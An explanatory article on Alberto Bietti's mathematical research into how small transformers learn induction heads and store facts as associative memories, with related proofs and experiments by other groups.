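# Alberto Bietti on the theory of how transformers learn as a route to interpretability

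## Why Bietti studies small transformers on artificial tasks

Alberto Bietti is an applied mathematician who studies how transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, learn their abilities during training. According to the Simons Foundation's *Alberto Bietti, Ph.D.* page, he joined the Flatiron Institute in New York as a research scientist in August 2023, after a doctorate at Inria in Grenoble, a fellowship at New York University and time at Microsoft Research and Meta AI.

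In much of his recent work, Bietti and his co-authors take a transformer small enough to write down as a handful of matrices, train it on artificial text whose generating rule they chose, and then try to explain mathematically why training produces the mechanism they find inside. Other researchers had already seen some of these mechanisms in larger language models. The work is therefore closely related to mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to identify the computations inside a trained network, and aims to supply some theory for it. Bietti has given his reasons for working this way mainly in talk abstracts and in the introductions and discussions of joint papers, where they are also his co-authors' reasons.

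### How a transformer processes text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in some small models, single characters. It produces a probability for every token that could come next. The model represents each token in its vocabulary with a vector called an embedding, which may have a hundred or so entries in a small model and thousands in a large one. It starts with one embedding at each position in the text, and each layer adds to these vectors.

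A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, giving each a score. It converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, then combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second part, the feed-forward layer or MLP, then processes each position separately.

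Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developed a way to analyze this machinery in parts. Every layer reads from a running total, which they call the residual stream, and adds its own output back. The vector at any position is therefore the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added there. In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine which positions information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from them. The model scores each candidate next token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can expand a small model into separate paths from input to output and study each path alone.

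That expansion shows what each added layer makes possible. A model with no layers can use only the current token, so it can learn at most bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another (such as "Obama" after "Barack"). One layer of attention lets an earlier token change the probability of the next one. With two attention layers, the model can complete a pattern even if its tokens were never paired in training.

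### The induction head

Suppose a text contains "a b" and later "a" again. An induction head is a two-layer attention circuit that then predicts b. A circuit is a small set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the first layer, one head copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position holding b also carries a record that a came before it. In the second layer, another head at the new a compares a with those records, puts most of its attention weight on the position holding b, and copies b into the prediction. Strictly, "induction head" refers only to the second head, but that head cannot work without the first. The circuit does not depend on which tokens a and b are, so it can repeat an invented surname that never occurs in the training data.

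Because induction heads work regardless of the particular tokens, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) could test for them with repeated random sequences in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token after the earlier match and raised the odds of that token. They also followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short window early in training. The models gained most of their in-context learning in the same window, measured as the drop in prediction error between earlier and later tokens of a text. When a change to the architecture shifted the window, the heads and the in-context learning shifted together. Disabling the heads in small models reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

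Olsson and colleagues compared this approach to that of a neuroscientist who learns about a brain by watching it develop. They observed the window thoroughly but did not derive it from how training changes the weights.

### From the finished circuit to its training

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) took up that problem in *Birth of a Transformer*. They wanted to know how gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly at each step to reduce the prediction error, could build an induction head, and how the make-up of the training data affects the process.

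Bietti and his coauthors give a practical reason for this work. Language models are widely used but still produce hallucinations (fluent false statements) and reasoning errors, and reducing these failures requires understanding what happens inside the models. This concern motivates the research, but the experiments in *Birth of a Transformer* measure next-token prediction in a small model, and none of them measures hallucination.

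A language model uses both knowledge stored in its weights during training and new information from the prompt, and the two are hard to separate in ordinary text. If a model writes "Obama" after "Barack" in an article that has already used the full name, either source would have been enough, and the text alone does not show which one the model used. Bietti and his co-authors therefore generated sequences in which most tokens follow fixed, global bigram statistics, while certain tokens have a successor that holds only within that one sequence. They know which kind of knowledge each prediction requires, so they can time the learning of each separately. Their two-layer model learns the global statistics quickly and the induction head more slowly. They can also change the generating rule, train again and see what difference it makes, which is much harder to do cleanly with a corpus of web pages.

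Bietti shares this starting point with circuit research. Elhage and colleagues also began with toy models, which had two layers or fewer and no feed-forward layers, and they called their limited understanding of feed-forward layers a major weakness. The main difference is that Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineer the circuit in a trained model, while Bietti tries to explain how training put it there. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti list mechanistic interpretability among the keywords of *Associative Memories with Heavy-Tailed Data*. In their slides on the same project, *Associative Memory with Heavy-Tailed Data*, Bottou, Bietti and colleagues present the matrices they study as building blocks of induction heads, which they call "the foundations of circuits".

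*Iteration Head* (2024), which Bietti's 2023 co-author Vivien Cabannes led without him, gives the plainest account of how two approaches to studying transformers differ. Top-down work tries to extract algorithms from transformers "in the wild", while bottom-up work builds an understanding of small models that should carry over to bigger ones. Cabannes's group takes the bottom-up approach and remarks that some top-down findings might be fallacious, a view Bietti has not endorsed. The paper also shows how a good artificial task can be simple and still isolate the ability being studied. To study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, the group chose iterative algorithms because they are hard for transformers to learn by predicting the answer directly and comparatively easy to learn with the steps written out.

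The nearest thing to a rationale in Bietti's own name is the abstract he uses for talks. The undated one in the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar* is almost word for word the abstract of the 2023 paper, and it rests the case on reliability: as more people come to use language models, making the models dependable requires a better grasp of how they work inside. Salvi, in *Mini-mini course Alberto Bietti at Tor Vergata, June 30*, announced a three-hour course in Rome with an abstract whose first three sentences are identical. (The announcement gives the day as a Tuesday and no year; since Bietti moved to Flatiron in 2023, that has to be 2026.)

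The research described after those three sentences has changed a lot. The seminar abstract covers a single artificial task, with global and in-context bigrams. The later Rome course covers "toy tasks for reasoning and factual recall", along with results on how much a matrix can store and on sample complexity, the number of training examples that learning requires. Bietti had worked on factual recall with Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). The additions fill a gap. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) counts the 2023 paper among several that analyse only the first few steps of training, and notes that such results typically rely on simplified settings and do not address storage capacity.

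In both talk abstracts, Bietti goes no further than reliability in justifying his research. Elhage and colleagues and Olsson and colleagues justify theirs partly by the safety problems of future, more powerful models. Bietti doesn't make that argument, and the abstracts don't show whether he would accept it.

### Weight matrices as associative memories

The idea that connects the tasks is the associative memory, a weight matrix that stores pairs of embeddings, so that presenting one of a pair returns the other. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be input vectors, and v₁, v₂ and so on output vectors. The matrix is

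W = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Each term vⱼuᵢᵀ is a matrix that holds one pairing, and the number aᵢⱼ is the strength of that pairing. The memory is read by multiplying W by an input uᵢ and taking the dot product of the result with each candidate output vⱼ, which gives a score for that output. If the input vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of the output vectors, the score for vⱼ is exactly aᵢⱼ. Every other term is zero because it contains the dot product of two perpendicular vectors.

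A language model's token embeddings usually can't all be exactly perpendicular. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 mutually perpendicular vectors, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in the embeddings. The analysis in *Birth of a Transformer* instead relies on random vectors, which are almost perpendicular when the number of dimensions d is large. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

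We can test how well this works by storing 65 pairs of random unit vectors in 128 dimensions, each pair with strength 1, and presenting u₁.

The correct output, v₁, gets a score of 1 from its own pair. Each of the other 64 pairs adds the product of two small dot products. These products are typically about 1/128 in size and as often negative as positive, so together they shift the score by roughly √64/128, or 0.06, in either direction.

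The score for a wrong output, say v₂, depends mostly on two small overlaps. The memory returns something close to v₁, which overlaps slightly with v₂, and the input u₁ overlaps slightly with u₂, so it weakly retrieves v₂. Each overlap has a variance of 1/128, and the remaining 63 pairs add a total of 63/128². The total variance is about 0.0195, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14 around an average of 0. Even the highest of the 64 wrong scores will usually be only about a third, well below 1.

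Increasing the number of dimensions to 512 reduces the spread of the wrong scores to about 0.06. Storing more pairs makes retrieval less reliable. With 1,000 pairs in 128 dimensions, the spread doubles to 0.28, the correct score also becomes noisy, and a few of the 999 wrong scores will come close to it. A matrix's storage capacity is the number of pairs it can hold before retrieval fails.

Two further points make this a plausible picture of a transformer's weights. First, when a single matrix maps inputs to scores for the next token, each step of gradient descent adds terms of the form vⱼuᵢᵀ, the same form in which the memory stores its pairs. The terms are positive for the token that came next and negative for each other token, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Second, the pairs can encode rules as well as facts. A matrix that pairs each position in the text with the one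 before it stores a rule that an induction head needs in its first layer. Bottou and colleagues write more generally that learning is arguably the discovery and memorization of abstract rules.

The memory picture also makes it easier to see how the theory could be useful. *Birth of a Transformer* names five areas where it might help: optimization, data selection, interpretability, fine-tuning and model editing. To take editing as an example, if a matrix returns v₁ for u₁ and the right answer has changed to v₃, adding (v₃ − v₁)u₁ᵀ replaces the old answer with the new one and barely disturbs the other pairs, provided the vectors are nearly perpendicular. For data selection, it would help to know which frequencies in the training text speed up or delay a given memory. Researchers have since pursued at least one of the five areas. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) adopts the factual-recall setting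 of the later work to study how Muon, an optimizer that evens out each weight update across directions, changes the order in which a small transformer learns.

### What the simplification buys and what it costs

All of this depends on being able to name the pairs a given matrix should contain. That is possible in the 2023 model, which has two layers with one attention head each and embeddings frozen at their random starting values. Bietti and his coauthors can write down in advance the ideal memory for each matrix they train, then measure at any moment in training how much of that memory the real matrix holds. *Birth of a Transformer* acknowledges that this clear assignment of roles is "lost in models with more heads and layers". A job that one matrix did can then spread over several, and the weights alone no longer show which component does what. The paper's appendix concludes that larger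 models call for causal methods, which change an internal state of the model and test whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Circuit researchers already work in this way.

The closing discussion names more features of real models that the paper leaves out. Real models learn their embeddings, and learned embeddings have structure that random ones lack. Real models also split the matrix that compares positions into two factors, which may change how training shapes it. Their nonlinear feed-forward layers may store richer associations than a single matrix can. Bietti and his coauthors expect that explaining transformers trained on language will require more elaborate models than theirs.

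How much the omissions matter depends on what one wants to carry over to large models. The precedent for carrying over a mechanism is encouraging. Researchers first found the induction head in toy models, and Connor Leahy of the company Conjecture said in Nautilus' *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, "The thing they found in toy models translates to the larger models." But that precedent covers only the presence of a circuit. Bietti and his co-authors also want to carry over an account of how and when the circuit forms, and two networks could develop the same circuit in different ways, particularly if one learned its embeddings during training and the other kept them frozen.

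## How a two-layer transformer learns to copy from context

*Birth of a Transformer* follows one induction head from random weights to a working circuit.

### The task

The training data are strings of 256 characters that read like garbled Shakespeare. Bietti and his co-authors measured how often each of 65 characters follows each other one in a small Shakespeare file, then used those frequencies to generate every string one character at a time. A few characters, called triggers, are exceptions. For each new string, the generator draws an output character for every trigger, and that output follows the trigger wherever it appears in the string. If the draw gives "k" for the trigger "a", then "k" follows every "a" in that string, while in the next string it might be "m".

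A model cannot tell from the string what comes after the first "a". From the second "a" onwards, it can be right every time by looking back. The paper's in-context accuracy counts only these later occurrences. In most of the experiments all 65 outputs are equally likely, so a model that ignored the string would be right about 1.5% of the time.

The task's triggers can be fixed, meaning the same characters are triggers in every string, or random, meaning the generator picks new ones for each string, so the model can't learn them in advance. A standard two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer got over 99% of the outputs right with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. A one-layer transformer got about 55% right. That is far above chance, so one layer extracts something useful from the string, but it doesn't copy reliably.

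With fixed triggers, the second-layer head looks back only when the current character is one of the triggers used in training, which suggests that the attention weights store a list of them. With random triggers, it looks back for any repeated character. The model then usually copies the character it finds, but tends to rely on the general frequencies if that character is already among the most likely successors. This makes sense because an odd pair such as "q" then "x" is good evidence that "q" is a trigger in this string, unlike a common pair such as "t" then "h".

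### Three memories that make an induction head

For the detailed study, Bietti and his co-authors simplified the network. They assigned random values to the embeddings, the output vectors and three of the four matrices that the two heads use to copy information, and froze them. They also replaced the query matrices with the identity, so a single matrix in each layer determines where attention goes. Training changes only four matrices: the attention matrices of the two layers (W_K¹ and W_K²), the output matrix of the second layer (W_O²) and a linear feed-forward layer (W_F).

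The frozen copying matrices are still useful because multiplying an embedding by a large random matrix gives a new vector nearly perpendicular to the old one, which the network can use as a separate label. If w_E(a) means "this character is a", the relabelled version r(a) can mean "the character before this one was a". The same residual stream can hold both with little interference.

Write p_t for the embedding of position t, w_U(k) for the output vector of character k, and s(k) for the label that the second head attaches to k when it copies it. The induction head then consists of three associative memories:

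W_K¹ = Σₜ p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ

W_K² = Σₖ w_E(k) r(k)ᵀ

W_O² = Σₖ w_U(k) s(k)ᵀ

In a string that contains "ak" and later another "a", the first memory pairs each position with the one before it, so the "k" position attends to the first "a" and receives r(a). The second memory pairs each possible trigger with its own "came before" label, so the later "a" attends to the "k" position, which carries r(a). The head copies "k" from there as s(k), and the third memory turns s(k) into a high score for "k". The feed-forward layer can hold the Shakespeare frequencies by storing each pair of characters with a strength equal to the logarithm of its probability.

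To test whether training arrives at this design, the paper uses a memory recall probe. For every pair that a matrix should contain, the probe presents the input and checks whether the right partner gets the highest score. Recall is the fraction of pairs that pass. If W_K¹ has a recall of 0.5, the predecessor gets the highest score for half of the positions. The probe ignores the margin between the top score and the others, so a matrix can have perfect recall while the attention it produces is still weak and spread out. For the feed-forward layer, the paper instead measures how far the layer's predictions are from the true frequencies.

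### The order of learning

In one experiment Bietti and his co-authors removed the feed-forward layer, trained only on the outputs of five random triggers, and held some of the matrices fixed for the first 300 steps. The output matrix W_O² learned its pairs even when it trained alone, with attention still spread almost evenly over the string, though the predictions were poor at that stage. The attention matrices learned nothing until W_O² had been trained. It was easier to learn the second-layer attention matrix with the first-layer one frozen than the reverse, but training both together worked better still.

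So the circuit forms from the top down, starting with the output matrix, then the second-layer attention, then the first. The output matrix, W_O², comes first because attending to the right character improves the prediction only if the network can turn that character into a score. Until W_O² can do this, gradient descent doesn't push attention toward any particular position.

Freezing parts of the network during training gives stronger evidence about how an ability forms than removing parts afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that disabling an induction head in a trained model shows only that the model relies on the head at that point, not that the circuit's formation produced the ability.

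When all four matrices trained together on complete strings, the model learned the global frequencies first. The probe score for W_O² also rose early, but in-context predictions improved only slightly until the slower attention matrices caught up.

The data considerably affected how quickly in-context learning developed. It was slower with fewer triggers, rare fixed triggers, or random triggers. Based on its probes, the paper attributes the first two delays to W_O², which receives fewer examples of outputs, and the third to the attention matrices, which must store more possible triggers. W_K¹ learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, probably because the circuit mostly needs to detect a trigger's first appearance, which tends to come early in a string.

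Varied outputs helped the model generalize. A network trained on uniformly drawn outputs did well on test outputs that followed the Shakespeare frequencies, but a network trained on Shakespeare-like outputs did worse on uniform ones. One possible explanation in the paper's appendix is that the feed-forward layer already predicts ordinary successors well, which leaves little error for the induction head to learn from.

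Late in training, W_O² and W_F begin to compete, and both drift slightly from the memories the paper predicted for them. The feed-forward layer receives the induction head's output as part of its input and may start to use it, for instance to detect whether a character is a trigger in the current string. Bietti and his co-authors accept that their guess about the ideal memories may then no longer be accurate. This limits how well weights can be read as memories, even in a network they designed so that each matrix would have one identifiable role.

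The general pattern held in a fuller network with a nonlinear feed-forward layer, normalization and all parameters trained, including the embeddings. The loss, accuracy and probes behaved much as before. When each layer had four heads, one first-layer head did most of the previous-character lookup, but several second-layer heads shared the induction step.

### How one gradient step can find the right memory

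W_O² can learn while attention is spread evenly, even though its input then mixes together the whole string. According to the paper, this is because the gradient averages over many examples, which cancels out whatever is unrelated to the answer.

Its simplest example has an input x = w_E(y) + p_t, the embedding of a character y plus that of a random position t. The task is to name y and ignore the position. Suppose there are N equally likely characters and the matrix starts at zero, so that each character gets a probability of 1/N. One gradient step of size η then gives

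W₁ = (η/N) Σₖ w_U(k)(μₖ − μ̄)ᵀ

where μₖ is the average input when the answer is k, and μ̄ is the average over all inputs. Position has nothing to do with the answer, so both averages contain the same positional part, p̄. Writing w̄ for the average character embedding, we get

μₖ − μ̄ = (w_E(k) + p̄) − (w̄ + p̄) = w_E(k) − w̄

and the positional part is gone. Now present a new input, w_E(y) + p_t. If all the embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, the new p_t contributes nothing either, and the score for character k is

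(η/N)(1 − 1/N) if k = y, and −η/N² otherwise.

The correct character therefore scores about η/N. With 65 characters and a step size of 1, its score is 0.015, compared with −0.0002 for each wrong character. After a single step, the correct character always has the highest score. The probabilities are still close to 1 in 65, but a larger step would widen the gap.

The same reasoning applies to the induction head. *Birth of a Transformer* states, as an informal theorem, that in a simplified setting three gradient steps are enough to learn it, one each on W_O², W_K² and W_K¹, in that order.

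In the first step, attention is uniform, so the input to W_O² is an average over all T positions. When the answer is k, the string always contains k, while other characters appear no more often than usual. Subtracting the averages therefore leaves a small component for k, and the score for the correct pair is about η/(NT), a factor of T smaller than in the example. Predictions are still close to random because the network doesn't yet distinguish the output from the other characters in the string.

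The second step uses what W_O² has learned. The untrained first layer gives every position an average of the characters up to that point. The trigger has more weight in that average just after it first appears than later, when the average includes more characters. This slightly higher weight at the output's position is enough for W_K² to learn to match each trigger with its own label.

By now the second layer attends to every position from the trigger's first appearance onwards, because the averages at those positions all contain the trigger. The third step narrows this attention. Attending to the output helps the prediction, and the trigger is always exactly one position before the output, so the gradient on W_K¹ favours the previous position.

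The theorem assumes infinite data by using the population loss, which averages over all possible strings. It also trains the layers in a chosen order, with one step each. The derivation allows only one trigger, scores only its second occurrence, and simplifies how both attention layers work. Bietti and his co-authors leave finite data and finite dimensions to future work, although in a numerical check, a one-step estimate of W_O² extracted useful signal from a handful of batches of 8,192 characters.

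The proof as written also doesn't cover the network in the experiments. In the second step, the useful signal is of order 1/T and the bound on the error is of order T/N, where T is the string length and N is the number of distinct characters. The bound therefore guarantees success only when N is much larger than T², but the experiments use 65 distinct characters and strings of length 256. The paper describes the bound as crude and says a finer one is possible, so the argument may well hold more widely.

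### What later proofs added

In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) object that the 2023 paper offers "partial theoretical properties" and does not fully characterize the training process. The objection is fair, because the theorem shows that three well-chosen steps would build an induction head, not that ordinary training takes that route.

Their own proof follows training continuously, from small initial weights to convergence. The network has to learn two things at once, an induction head and a fixed rule that copies the token two places before the current one. It learns most of the fixed rule quickly, then makes almost no progress on the induction head for a long time, then learns it suddenly and converges. The length of this plateau grows in proportion to sequence length.

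Wang and colleagues attribute part of the delay to attention scores depending on the product of a query weight and a key weight. If both start near zero, each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so they grow exponentially from tiny values, which looks like no change followed by a jump. The weights that encode position enter the score directly, so they don't have this slow start. The simplified network in *Birth of a Transformer* can't show this effect because it fixes the query matrices.

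The complete description covers only a very small model. The model has six trainable parameters, its tokens are single random numbers instead of characters, and its first layer finishes training before its second begins. Bietti and his co-authors observed the reverse order, and because the proof assumes an order, it doesn't show which one a network would follow by itself. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained both layers of an ordinary two-layer transformer together on WikiText-2, a collection of natural text. The loss again plateaued while the model learned the positional weights, then fell as the query and key weights grew.

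Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove convergence for richer data, where each token can depend on several earlier ones and the rule changes from sequence to sequence. Their network learns a generalized induction head, which compares several preceding tokens instead of one. The first attention layer copies the preceding tokens, the feed-forward layer selects the ones that matter, and the second attention layer finds earlier positions where the selected tokens match.

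Chen and colleagues also impose the stages, training the feed-forward layer first, then the first attention layer, then the second. Their proof also needs each first-layer head to start out weighted towards a different position. They justify the staging by arguing that the three parts learn at very different speeds, and they report similar convergence when all three train together. Their order differs from Bietti's, but the two results don't really conflict, because the order depends partly on what is left to train, and their second attention layer has only one trainable number and no output matrix to learn. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) also relies on a simplification, proving that gradient descent finds an induction head in a reduced model whose other parts are treated as already close to optimal.

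The best theoretical support for the top-down order comes from Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They give a two-layer network a list of labeled items, then repeat one item, and the network must return its label. They prove that, under idealized conditions, training takes place entirely in 19 dimensions, however large the network is. In their experiments, only three of the 19 parameters mattered, one each for the output, the second attention layer and the first. Training those three alone gave nearly the same curves.

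Muşat and colleagues prove that when the three parameters train together, they always emerge in the order output, second layer, first layer. This is the same order as in *Birth of a Transformer*, and it arises without being imposed. The output parameter takes time proportional to N to emerge, because untrained attention returns an average in which the correct label has a share of about 1/N. The second layer then takes time proportional to N², because both layers have diluted the signal it learns from. The first layer follows quickly. When the list is long, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to form.

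This proof has its own idealizations, including perpendicular inputs, weights that start at exactly zero, and a repeated item that is always last in the list. It also assumes, based on experiments, that the other 16 parameters can be ignored. Because the task has no global frequencies to learn, the proof can't address the late competition between W_O² and the feed-forward layer. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) supports one part of the order, that attention learning can lag output-layer learning.

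### Positions late in the string

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) starts from a weakness in the 2023 model. According to the three-step theorem, how strongly position t attends to position t − 1 is proportional to the chance that the trigger first appears at t − 1, divided by t, so the learned link is weaker at later positions. When Wang and Sato trained such a network on strings of 256 tokens, its first layer failed to find the previous token at most positions after 128. The circuit can therefore miss a trigger that first appears in the second half of a string.

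The fault lies in how the model represents position. Bietti and his co-authors gave every position its own embedding, so the network has to learn "5 comes after 4" and "200 comes after 199" as separate facts. Wang and Sato instead used relative positions, which encode how far back a token is. The network then needs only one rule, "look one back", which it can learn from every part of the string. Their model stored over 90% of the desired pairs, and the link no longer weakened with distance into the string. However, their version ties the rule to the tokens seen in training, so it does not activate on a new token, while the absolute version still can.

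They also work out how copied and general knowledge combine. In an idealized network with sharply focused attention, the score for token v after token q is roughly

log π(v | q) + τ · f

where π(v | q) is the general probability of v after q, f is the share of q's earlier appearances in the string that v followed, and τ is the strength of the induction head's output. Say v has followed q every time so far but has a general probability of only 1%, while the usual successor has 50%. Copying wins if τ is larger than log(0.50/0.01), or about 3.9. A weaker induction head would lose to the general statistics even though the string itself is unanimous.

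### Why the onset looks sudden

Wang and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues both prove that a model can improve suddenly without any sudden change in the data. In experiments reported in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, Singh (2025) held chosen parts of a network's computation fixed during training and found that the abrupt appearance of the induction circuit comes from three sub-circuits that each develop smoothly. The ability appears late and quickly because it requires all three.

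*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training examples that contribute most to induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training, not concentrated around the jump. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in the critical window were masked. In *Patterning* (2026), however, reducing the weight of tokens that complete a repeated pattern almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and increasing it made them form earlier and in greater numbers. The two findings are compatible if the network builds the circuit gradually from many ordinary examples, so that removing most of them briefly has much less effect than suppressing them throughout training. This also fits the slower learning that Bietti and his co-authors saw when triggers were few or rare.

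The circuit may also change after it first forms. Singh found that in-context learning can fade with prolonged training, as strategies that rely on stored knowledge displace it while sharing two of its three sub-circuits. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracks three language models of about a billion parameters and finds that induction appears early, but the heads responsible for it change substantially afterwards. Most of the final heads were present within about the first 1% of training, while other heads that had been strong at induction later lost the pattern. The proofs above explain how a first induction head can form but don't cover these later changes.

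## How transformers store facts

An induction head can only repeat something that is already in the text. To complete "The capital of France is", a model usually needs a fact stored in its weights.

Researchers studying trained language models looked for these facts before Bietti did. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues interpreted feed-forward layers as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the input (the key) triggers a stored output (the value). In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal interventions to identify the middle feed-forward layers as the main store of facts about a subject. Others then used this picture to edit facts by changing targeted weights, as Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues recount in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026).

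This work suggested where the facts are, but not how many a layer of a given size can hold or how training puts them there. Bietti helped develop two accounts of this. In the earlier one, the embeddings are random and frozen, and later weights look up the facts. In the 2026 account, the learned embeddings contain the facts themselves.

### How much one matrix can hold

*Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies a single associative memory, a d × d matrix with random input and output embeddings. The inputs follow a Zipf law, as words roughly do. The x-th most common input has probability proportional to x^(−α), so a few inputs are very common and most are rare.

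In their setting, the matrix holds at most about d pairs, although it has d² entries. It does best by storing the d most common pairs with equal strength and leaving out the rest. The error is then the total probability of the omitted pairs, which is proportional to d^(−(α−1)). If α is 2, doubling the dimension d halves this error. A second error term, T^(−1+1/α), covers pairs that never appeared in the T training examples, and increasing d does not reduce it.

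Gradient descent doesn't automatically store pairs in this way. One step on a very large batch gives each pair a strength proportional to its frequency, so the common pairs obscure the rare ones. A pair is then recoverable only if the square of its probability is above a noise level of about 1/d, which leaves roughly d^(1/(2α)) pairs. With α = 2 and 10,000 dimensions, that is about 10 pairs instead of about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Smaller batches, larger learning rates and the Adam optimizer all make the strengths more equal, and each reduced the error in the paper's experiments.

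### Competition between facts during training

Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, follow the same kind of matrix through training. They track each pair's margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. If the embeddings are perpendicular, every margin only grows. The margins of frequent pairs grow faster at first, but those of rare pairs catch up, and the matrix eventually stores all the pairs with equal strength.

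Overlapping embeddings change this. Suppose there are two inputs with probabilities p₁ and p₂, their embeddings have dot product α (no longer the Zipf exponent), and each has its own answer. A gradient step of size η changes the first margin by

Δm₁ = cη [ p₁/(1 + e^(m₁)) − αp₂/(1 + e^(m₂)) ]

and the second by the same expression with 1 and 2 swapped. The constant c is 2 if the output vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The subtracted term is interference from the other input.

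With p₁ = 0.75, α = 0.95 and a large step size of 10, the first step from zero raises the common input's margin to 5.1 and lowers the rare input's margin to −4.6, so the model is confidently wrong on the rare input. That error dominates the second step, which brings the margins to 0.5 and 0.2. Both answers are now right, but the third step lowers the rare margin to −2.9. These oscillations look like sudden spikes in the loss on a training curve, but they eventually die out and both margins stay positive. They are harmless here, and the large steps that cause them also speed up the later stages of training.

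When the matrix is too small for all the pairs, the competition can cause errors that remain after training. Even with three inputs in two dimensions, the weights that minimize the training loss can get the most frequent pair wrong. The spikes and oscillations also appeared when Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti trained the simplified two-layer copying transformer. They caution that larger models have features their analysis omits, such as normalization layers and adaptive optimizers, and that these may cause different instabilities.

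### Facts with a subject and a relation

Most facts involve more than one input. For example, the answer "Paris" depends on both a subject, France, and a relation, capital. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, by Nichani, Lee and Bietti, deals with this case and also raises the estimate of how much one matrix can store.

The higher estimate applies when every input has a different answer. Interference from N pairs then adds up to about √N/d, as in the example of 65 pairs in 128 dimensions, and stays small until N approaches d². If many inputs share an answer, their output vectors coincide, the interference from each pair rises from about 1/d to about 1/√d, and capacity can fall to around d. With distinct answers, storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. The same holds for a feed-forward layer, whose capacity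 is about its width times d. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) continues work on this question.

In the task for the full transformer, a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens, and the model must give the answer. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove that one layer can store all the facts in either of two places.

In one construction, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their embeddings, and the feed-forward layer uses the sum to look up the answer. The other construction needs no feed-forward layer. The attention weights turn "France" into a sum of the vectors for everything known about France, and "capital" into a sum of the vectors for every capital. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. This relies on the paper's assumption that no two relations share an answer.

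In experiments, the number of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with its total parameter count, across a range of model shapes. Feed-forward parameters could replace attention parameters, as long as attention kept enough capacity to filter out irrelevant tokens. A counting argument shows that, with the embeddings fixed, no design could improve on this linear scaling by more than logarithmic factors.

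The paper also analyses training in a simplified model with linear attention and perpendicular embeddings. When there are many more subjects than relations, each relation appears in many more examples than each subject, and the model learns to use the relation first. For a while, it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the loss started near log 32, stayed near log 8 for a time, and then fell to zero. A model with ordinary attention and random embeddings had a similar plateau.

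Nichani, Lee and Bietti call this the hallucination stage. It relates directly to the unreliability that Bietti gives as a reason for his research. But the stage ends once the toy model has learned the subjects, so hallucinations in a finished language model may have other causes.

### The challenge from learned embeddings

All these results treat the embeddings as given, because a transformer uses the same embeddings for many purposes and they cannot be arranged to suit any single memory. The 2023 scaling-law paper had already shown that if training can change the embeddings, it can give each input the output vector of its answer, and the matrix only has to pass that vector on. With 100 inputs and 5 possible answers, two dimensions were then enough for zero error. Cabannes and colleagues thought this solution unrealistic in a transformer, where different heads must retrieve different answers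 from the same embedding.

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) showed that learned embeddings take on a useful structure even when a plain lookup would be enough. Their facts are the links of a large graph in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one root. The model memorizes every link, and for some of the paths it also learns to predict the first node after the root from the node at the far end. It is then tested on the remaining paths.

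With a lookup, the model would have to trace the path back one link at a time, without being trained on the intermediate steps. That should be extremely hard to learn, and models with frozen embeddings did fail. With learned embeddings, accuracy reached 100% on some graphs, and the method worked on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to 10 steps. Training had moved the embeddings of nodes on the same path closer together, so the model could choose the root's neighbour whose embedding best matched the far end. The nodes clustered even when the model trained only on individual links.

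In geometric memorization, a transformer stores facts in the arrangement of its embeddings. An associative memory scores two items by looking up their pair in a matrix. A geometric memory instead scores them by how well their embeddings align, so it can relate items that never appeared together in training.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues use the capacity theorem of Nichani, Lee and Bietti to argue that a lack of room for lookup can't explain the result. Their models have about 400 dimensions, enough for roughly 160,000 associations, which is more than the graphs require. On small graphs, the same networks could fit the data by lookup when the embeddings were frozen. Lookup was also quicker to learn, taking 2 steps of gradient descent versus about 100 for the geometry. Why training moves on to the geometric solution is still an open question.

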